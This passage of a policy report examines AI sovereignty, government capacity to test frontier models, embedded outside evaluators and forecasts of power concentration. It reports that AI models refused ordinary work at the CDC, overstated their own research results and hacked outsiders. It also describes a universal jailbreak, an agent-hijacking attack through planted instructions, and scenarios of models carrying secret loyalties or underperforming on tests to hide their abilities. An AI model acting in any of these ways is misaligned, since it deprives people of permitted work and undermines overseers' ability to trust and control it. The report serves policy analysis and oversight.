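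The Gulf states have more money and can spend it more freely. Saudi Arabia owns HUMAIN, a developer that builds Arabic models, and the United Arab Emirates is working with Microsoft on a government cloud. A possible $10 billion investment in OpenAI by Emirati funds would buy only about 0.7% of the company at the valuation OpenAI was seeking. That stake would not let Abu Dhabi decide who gets access to OpenAI's models, though it might earn a good return.

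Kalash notes that Britain treats data centres as critical national infrastructure and funds public supercomputers for researchers. The newest large one, Isambard-AI in Bristol, runs on Nvidia chips. These machines let British scientists work without going through an American cloud company, though the next upgrade still depends on American export policy.

Singh and Sengupta offer a model of how a government should spend. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data, computing, control of models, and norms (local languages and values). Each extra dollar adds less than the last. Control of models also gets a bonus of θ × D × C, where D and C are the scores for data and computing and θ measures how strongly they reinforce each other. A country with 0.8 for computing and 0.1 for data gets a bonus of 0.08θ, while one with 0.45 for each gets about 0.20θ, so buying chips without preparing data is a poor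 use of money.

The model also gives a best level of openness to foreign technology, O, between 0 and 1:

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe the benefits of openness and how fast they diminish, λ is the government's sensitivity to risk, and p is the risk that each unit of openness adds. More benefit means more openness, and more risk means less. This is sensible, but it assumes that risk rises smoothly and that the planner chooses it, and neither was true of the events of June 2026.

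### Two dependences

A government that relies on a foreign model depends on the company that makes it and on that company's government. The company can raise prices, change the model or refuse a customer. Its government can order it to stop serving foreign customers, whatever the company has promised them.

In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable to comply with the American ban on foreign users. A bank in Lagos that had paid its bill and broken no rules lost the model as suddenly as a bank in Moscow would have. Anthropic could not lawfully honour the Lagos bank's contract. British users also lost access, even though their government had examined Fable before release.

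Foreign users also waited longer to regain full access. In July, after Fable had returned for everyone, Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled the terms between them, and foreign customers, unlike American ones, had no member of Congress to complain to.

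Depending on a company and depending on its government call for different precautions. A government worried about Anthropic can sign a second contract with OpenAI, but this gives little protection against an American export order because both companies are under US jurisdiction. Adding a Chinese supplier would reduce that risk but also expose the government to decisions made in Beijing, which spent part of the summer discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

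Companies can also distrust each other. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's coding tool from 10 July, after a developer found code in it that checked whether users were in China. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic added the code to stop competitors from copying its models, and said it would remove the code.

### Open weights as a way out

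When a government downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, no company or foreign government can switch the model off or recall it. Many users already run Chinese models this way. In a study that Lin cites, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of model downloads worldwide, compared with 15.9% for American models.

Open models only partly free a country from dependence on foreign developers, because models age quickly. A ministry that downloaded the best open model in 2026 will want a better one in 2027, and someone abroad will decide whether to publish it. Alibaba's decision to keep back its newest flagship shows that the supply can shrink without any government order. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) raises the same concern for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen.

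Running a large model also takes chips, which most countries import, and staff who can update and test it. The weights contain whatever their developer trained into them, which can include Chinese content rules. Users can retrain a model to remove some of this, but they have to find it first, and developers rarely publish the training data that would help.

Open weights therefore work best as a backup. A hospital system that normally uses Fable could keep an open model ready and switch to it during a shutdown, accepting worse results for a few weeks. This would have been enough in June, but it would help much less against a permanent ban if closed models kept improving faster than open ones.

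Publishing weights lets China gain influence despite its shortage of chips, because the models run on other people's machines. But it gives up the kind of leverage Farrell and Newman describe, since a state cannot cut anyone off from a file they already have. The October draft seems intended to preserve some influence and some control by letting open releases continue while officials monitor the most capable models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing will have to accept that some models will eventually be dangerous. It would then have to choose between releasing those models openly and keeping control of them.

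### What so few cases can show

Only the United States and China have several frontier developers, and the two countries differ in nearly everything that might matter, including courts, elections, access to chips and the size of their capital markets. If Chinese models are months behind, registration might be slowing them down, but American chip controls could explain the gap just as well. Adding Europe to the comparison does not help much, because Europe was short of developers before the AI Act.

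Relations between companies and the state in China may also look more harmonious than they are, because there is less public evidence of disputes. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in open court, so judgments and emails are public. A Chinese company that disagreed with a ministry would probably argue in private, and outsiders would see only the agreement that followed.

Governments also influence each other. China's computing threshold matches those in a 2023 American order and California's SB 53, and China's Commerce Ministry said it had drawn on international practice. Beijing's talks about restricting its models came after the alarm over Mythos. Two countries may adopt similar controls because the technology forced both to, or because one copied the other.

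Changes within one country are easier to interpret, since more stays the same. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: light rules, a crackdown from 2020, looser rules from 2022 and an unsettled period after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. It links these swings to economic growth and to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology. The Communist Party ruled throughout, so one-party rule alone cannot explain why companies had much more freedom in 2023 than in 2021.

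## Technical competence: whether governments can judge what companies build

The European Commission can take a model off the market, and the US Commerce Department can restrict its export, but officials need to know what a model can do before they can use either power sensibly. The developer nearly always knows this first and provides much of what officials learn.

### Why regulators end up asking the company

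A developer sees a model's training data, failed early versions and odd behaviour in internal use before anyone outside does, and decides what to pass on. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a zero for disclosure of how it acquired the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models, because the company had offered only one general sentence on the subject. DeepSeek published no pre-release safety tests when it released its v3.2 model in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or kept them private.

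Governments could check more for themselves if they employed more people who understand the technology. But US federal salaries stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies pay even average AI specialists, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. IFP, a Washington think tank, says that competition keeps much of the knowledge secret and that policymakers' briefings are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". To find out how dangerous a new model is, officials may therefore have to ask the company that hopes to sell it.

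A company can answer officials' questions honestly but incompletely, because its staff mostly test for failures they have thought of. Officials can also make mistakes by not asking the company, as the Pentagon seems to have done when it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation.

### Three public testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, is probably the strongest public tester. It had tested more than 30 leading models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but had shared the results mainly with government and the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, was its first public analysis of those results. *Updates on AISI's work* lists more recent results, including an October 2026 test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper.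 If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has just over a sixth of AISI's funding and less than a third of its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The companies write those cards, and CAISI may have unpublished findings, so this is only a rough measure of the difference between the two institutes.

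CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it on loan from a federal technology fund. IFP budgets about $350,000 for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 43 people and no computing. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP wants CAISI to grow, but its $84 million estimate is close to the nearly $100 million that Representative Jay Obernolte said was needed, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House prepared its request of $27 million for 2027 before Mythos appeared.

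More money would not remove every obstacle to hiring. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The people who know frontier models best have usually worked for a company that makes them, so a government that distrusts one of those companies will find it harder to hire from an already small group. Still, low pay does not keep everyone away. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, and UK AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

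The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's consent, but it has only 36 people to do the work. Britain's AISI has more expertise but, like CAISI in the US, can evaluate a model only if the developer invites it to.

### Two tests and what came of them

AISI's spring 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrates what a public tester can find out and what it can do about what it finds. The figures come from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

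In the part of the evaluation that measured hacking ability, AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It seemed about as good as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole attack. Anthropic had kept Mythos off general sale, but OpenAI planned to sell GPT-5.5 to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

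AISI therefore also tested the safeguards. After six hours, its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that generally gets round its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. OpenAI released the model although AISI had been unable to test that version properly.

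In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim complains that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe. He does not claim that the model was dangerous. His complaint seems right, though the test was still useful because it exposed a weakness that OpenAI then tried to fix. But AISI had no say in whether the fix was good enough.

CAISI had a similar experience with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access, studied how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about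 half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

OpenAI published this account itself and had good reason to choose an example that ended well, but the result is specific and embarrassing enough to be believable. The result came after the product had been released and already had users.

### June 2026 as a test of capacity

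After the Fable withdrawal and the restrictions on GPT-5.6, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". He blamed this on officials being dismissive of the risks, and called the resulting approval system "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026).

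Khan's claim about hiring is too strong if taken literally, because the government had some experts. CAISI is small, but Transformer describes its technical staff as among the best in Washington. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle for influence among David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others, and CAISI's results apparently had little effect on it.

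Khan's claim about preparation was better supported. According to IFP, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. He also said the government had brought about an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but within two weeks both Fable and GPT-5.6 were available to everyone.

The administration's best answer to Khan is probably the June executive order, which put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the infrastructure agency in charge of measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA has plenty of hacking experts. Even Senator Ted Budd, who asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, calls CAISI's expertise world-class in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI has also invited experts to join as employees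 or guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These steps do less for risks outside hacking, such as biological weapons, and the NSA's results will mostly be secret.

Secrecy limited what the public learned in the Fable dispute, and more engineers would not have helped much with that. CAISI could have checked Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could do the same thing as Fable, and published the results. But the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing that month, so the public saw only Anthropic's own comparison.

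### Evaluators inside the companies

If governments cannot see enough of what companies build, outsiders working inside the companies might find problems. An employee of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems with a colleague from the research group Redwood. According to METR, both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

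In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. The terms below come mainly from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

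| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can examine | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most risk information, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
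| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, over four months | OpenAI can redact, and must confirm anything learned only from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

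OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can suppress a finding just because it is unflattering. METR may say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, and Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Anthropic's terms are clearly more generous. In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but under the November terms none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen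 the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. That is reasonable for a pilot, but an employee worried about a model is unlikely to raise the concern through a process that alerts the company.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, as the company partly admits, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for a regulator with a legal right of access, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Banks also get larger teams. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people would struggle just to read everything a frontier developer produces.

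METR does not need Anthropic's money, but it does need AI companies' models and data. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly five times CAISI's annual funding. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

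The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the best evidence of how this dependence can influence investigators without any threat from the developer. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

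Hired auditors also depend on the company for their fee. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law sets standards for those audits, and AI evaluation has no comparable standards yet. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before, which presumably includes Accenture, at least at first. Goodfire's independence is also open to question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

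None of these arrangements gives a government its own view of a model. Officials can read METR's reports but cannot tell METR what to examine next or see what Anthropic has redacted. The White House Accord does not specify how its outside auditors should work.

### What the companies don't know

Companies have gaps in competence too, including in security. CAISI and AISI both found ways past protections OpenAI's engineers had built. The week GPT-5.5 came out, a leak involving Mythos led Hashim to doubt that Anthropic could keep such a dangerous model secure. Developers also misjudge their own models. According to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, then later backed away from that explanation.

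Developers know even less about the work their customers do. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that a provider may understand a model's dangers better than anyone and still not know the local rules, contracts and approval procedures that make a particular action acceptable. Wang therefore thinks the organisation that will bear the consequences should decide. Wang works in industry and is promoting a system for recording such decisions, but the point about context is sound. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are a small example, since the agency knew what its work required and the model's training had not allowed for it.

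*Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) treats effective administration as a source of national power, comparable to chips or talent. A welfare office needs to know who may appeal against a decision, how long they have and what records a court will require, and a better AI model will not give it the legal authority to decide any of that.

Companies can close their gap more easily than governments can close theirs. OpenAI can pay whatever it takes to hire a former judge or intelligence official, while CAISI has to work within federal pay scales. But companies cannot buy classified information about foreign hackers, and Washington's change of course in June surprised them despite their lobbyists and advisers.

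### Whether expertise moves the final say

So far, authority over releases has followed legal power and bargaining strength more closely than knowledge. AISI had the best public testers but could not delay the release of GPT-5.5 until it had checked the repair. The Commerce Department got Fable withdrawn while making little use of its own testers. If it had listened to them, it might have made a better decision by demanding a narrower fix, but it would still have been the one deciding.

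Expertise can still affect who gets their way after a government has acted. Officials relied on help from Anthropic and OpenAI before lifting the summer's restrictions. A government that could have tested the models itself would have had less need to negotiate.

The most informative evidence would be an open disagreement in which a public tester with no legal power concludes that a finished model is unsafe and the developer disagrees. If the developer delayed the release without having to fear export controls or a lost contract, expertise alone would have shifted some authority to the tester. GPT-5.5 came close, but AISI never concluded that the final version was unsafe. The EU could provide the opposite case if the AI Office ordered a change to a model and then backed down because its 36 evaluators could not answer the developer's technical objections. Its legal authority would then be much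 weaker than the AI Act suggests.

Congress may create another test. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million, without obliging companies to follow its advice. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors, but companies could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. If such a law passed and developers began to postpone releases when CAISI objected, its expertise would be a plausible reason, and a much more plausible one if the White House had not also been pressing them to wait.

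## Strategic foresight: scenarios, forecasts and how well they have done

Testers such as AISI and CAISI can examine only models that already exist, and rules often take longer to prepare than models do. Illinois, for example, passed its audit law in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. So governments also have to plan for models that nobody has trained yet, including one that could make its developer too powerful to overrule.

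### How a company could outgrow its government

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, explains how this might happen in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She argues that defending against AI increasingly requires AI. Software companies already need models like Mythos to find security flaws before attackers do, and she expects that defending against fraud, propaganda and eventually armed drones will require AI too. Every army would then depend on AI to protect it from other armies' AI. This dependence is less worrying while several companies sell models of similar quality, as they have for the past couple of years, because a government can use one company's model to check another's.

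That could change if AI began doing AI research much faster than people can. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and A's newest model makes its research ten times as fast. By the time B builds an equally good model three months later, A has made as much progress as would take thirty months at today's pace. A's lead in ability has grown tenfold, though B is still only three months behind on the calendar.

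McGuire, Duffy and colleagues report in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could solve software problems that take experts nearly five hours, with 50% reliability. Two years earlier, AI could manage only two-minute tasks at that reliability.

The tenfold figure is an illustration, but some researchers take similar numbers seriously. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That would be nine times the recent pace. The example also assumes that B must build its own research model. If B could use A's, both companies would speed up together and the gap would stay at three months of progress.

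Cotra sees two ways for a company to turn such a lead into power over its government. The army and police might have to buy its model because nothing else could protect them, and the company might have trained that model to obey its chief executive instead of the chain of command. Or the company might keep the model to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

### Two remedies and their costs

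Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. B could then use A's model for research as soon as A's staff did, which would keep the gap between them small, and the government would know what A had. But criminals could buy the model too. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos internally while limiting outside access to chosen defenders. Selling only to approved buyers would reduce the danger, but someone would have to choose them, and the secret list of GPT-5.6 users is a poor precedent.

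Cotra would also require companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. This would make it harder to turn an army's AI against the government it serves, but gaps in the law would matter more. A model trained only to obey the law might have helped with the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow. Someone would also have to decide what the law requires when courts disagree, as two did over whether the Pentagon had to hear from Anthropic before designating it.

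Both remedies need an outside body to check that companies comply. METR's six staff at Anthropic are there by invitation, so a company with something to hide could choose not to invite them. Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, but this would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each company less time for safety work.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

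Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published in late November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

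Both statements could be true if research is getting harder and AI's help is offsetting the added difficulty. The October report is probably the better evidence, because it included figures and did less to advertise the company's models.

In a more direct test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report a similar finding from their own tests, where expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and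 on open-ended tasks.

These results make a tenfold speed-up today very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about 2028. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI until this year and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that AI will start to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. The comparison deserves some weight because progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. However, a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing a new training method requires expensive experiments. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but concludes that it is less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI's abilities.

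### Whether the government would act first

A common reply to Cotra is that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful and stop it. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of this, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. The numbers are gut estimates, partly combined in a simple model, so they are mostly useful for comparing the routes.

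The Fable withdrawal supports this reply, since the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best product off the market in one evening. But officials acted after Amazon's researchers had tested a model that was on public sale. The officials would have had much less evidence if Anthropic had kept Fable for internal use. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. They added that a company's leaders could tell a model loyal to them to do badly on tests, hiding its abilities from outsiders.

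Faster AI research would also leave the government less time to respond. At ten times today's pace, a company would make ten months of progress during a 30-day review. Fist and colleagues therefore want officials to get more information about automated AI research now and to decide in advance what level of automation would be dangerous. Under their proposal, if a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models.

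Others doubt the last step of such stories, in which whoever controls the AI defeats an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that taking power by force is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but part of its objection also applies to companies. A company that designed a new weapon would still have to manufacture it, and while it did so, soldiers could occupy its data centres. They would be less able to do this if they already relied on the company's AI.

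### When officials are the ones seizing power

Governments strong enough to control AI companies could misuse AI themselves. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that limit in three ways. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader alone. Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty that survives testing and passes to later models. Or a few people could keep the best tools for hacking, planning and weapons design for themselves.

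In their scenario, the United States puts all frontier AI development into one government project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later model. No outside body can detect it, because the project is far ahead of everyone else. The army adopts the models, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

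The report also estimates how large an AI workforce one organisation could command. By 2030 the largest AI company might have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI system needed as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. This is a very rough estimate, since the highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, but even a million tireless and obedient workers would be a large workforce for one person to command.

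The report acknowledges that all this depends on AI far more capable than today's. It also depends on armies giving autonomous weapons enough independence to act without soldiers. Armies will probably be cautious about this, although a rival that moved first would put pressure on them. A restriction like Anthropic's on lethal autonomous weapons would also slow this route to a coup.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also advise against a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. A government takeover of the leading company, the obvious answer to Cotra's scenario, could therefore increase the risk of a coup. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch similarly expects full or partial nationalisation to give the executive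 branch a great deal of control over the values and release timing of frontier models.

nonplus also thinks most of the danger involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, the first post from OpenAI's new foresight team, likewise argues that states may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers and raise money without willing taxpayers. OpenAI benefits when people worry about governments more than about companies, but Davidson and colleagues reached much the same view of the state and also warn about company executives.

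### Four scenario methods, checked against 2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently fired, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?* quotes him as expecting AI to unleash national security forces "not seen in half a century". *AI 2027* followed in 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a forecast of 2026 in 2021, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, set out five scenarios in *The future of AI*. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues described four possible futures for the research organisation RAND, and asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticise them.

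| Work | Method | Who controls AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Extends trends in computing and algorithms, then argues from how governments treat strategic weapons | The US government, through a national project |
| *AI 2027* | Tells one month-by-month story of the path its authors thought most likely | A leading company that works more and more closely with the government, until AI systems take over in one of two endings |
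| CFG | Varies how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, with two endings for each scenario | Anyone from ordinary users of open models to companies that no government can challenge |
| Pavel and colleagues | Describes contrasting futures and asks experts to criticise them | American companies, the US government, China or an international partnership |

Aschenbrenner could still prove right. Security officials became heavily involved in 2026, but they tried to control the release and use of models and left the research to the companies. The phrase "some form of" project is vague enough that a supporter might count an expanded version of the current reviews. The prediction would clearly fail if, at the end of 2028, companies still ran their own research and officials only tested the results.

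In *AI 2027*, officials discuss nationalising the leading company early in 2027 and join an oversight committee with it that autumn. The real government used force sooner, over a weakness in a product on public sale. By then it was also fighting one of the leading companies in court, a much less friendly relationship than in the story.

In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress stalls by late 2026 and talk of an AI arms race fades, which is nearly the opposite of what happened. Yet one of its endings has some of the study's best guesses. In that ending, a developer that normally publishes its weights hesitates in late 2027 because its new model is good at finding security flaws, and in 2028 governments ban publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In reality, Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and in October China proposed export licences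 for models above the same threshold. The "Big AI" scenario did worse on American policy. In it, deepfake crises push Washington towards restricting open models by 2027, but officials have mostly worried about hacking, and their framework does not cover open models.

RAND's first future, in which American companies lead and the government lags, described the United States fairly well until spring 2026. In the takeover scenario, fear of a catastrophe leads the government to seize AI development. That fear did arise, but officials responded with temporary restrictions and voluntary agreements. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the White House Accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Pavel and colleagues were wrong that AI lacks obvious inputs for governments to control, since advanced chips and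 the machines that make them are such inputs.

Forecasts made closer to the event were not much better. In their expectations for 2026, six fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations covered China, Europe, military adoption and state laws, but not a clash between the US government and an American developer. The Pentagon had already been pressing Anthropic privately since the previous autumn. McGuire and colleagues did much better on the technology, expecting the power of AI models to become undeniable during the year. This may be because AI's abilities have followed fairly steady trends, while the dispute with Anthropic depended on choices by a few people.

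### How the forecasters did

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to grade than scenarios. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. The table gives some of Todd's examples.

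| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
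| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd attributes some of the misses to forecasters expecting scores to rise by a steady number of points. On tests like these, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles both times. A forecaster who expects a rise from 10% to only 12% will therefore be far too low. Many people also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again, but it continued.

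*AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. In 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, reported that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had responded to faster progress in coding by lowering the level of ability he thought AI would need to automate it. He had thought a model would need to be 80% reliable on tasks that take a person three years, and now thought one-year tasks would be enough.

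Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most other tests were also fairly close. The exception was Cybench, which measures hacking ability, the skill that would alarm the White House a few months later. The median forecast for it was 20 percentage points too low.

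A government that planned around the typical superforecaster in 2025 would therefore have expected more time than it got. A government that believed the companies' forecasts would have been better prepared for Mythos, but it would have been trusting people who profit when others expect rapid progress. The companies' good record also covers only 18 months of one continuing trend, and if that trend had broken, most of them would have been wrong together. Their record is also limited to technology and revenue, and they were no better than anyone else at foreseeing what Washington would do in June.

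### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast this changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They criticise both those who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and those who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They propose asking which obstacles society should remove, perhaps by letting computer simulations replace part of a drug trial, and making society better at withstanding harm from AI.

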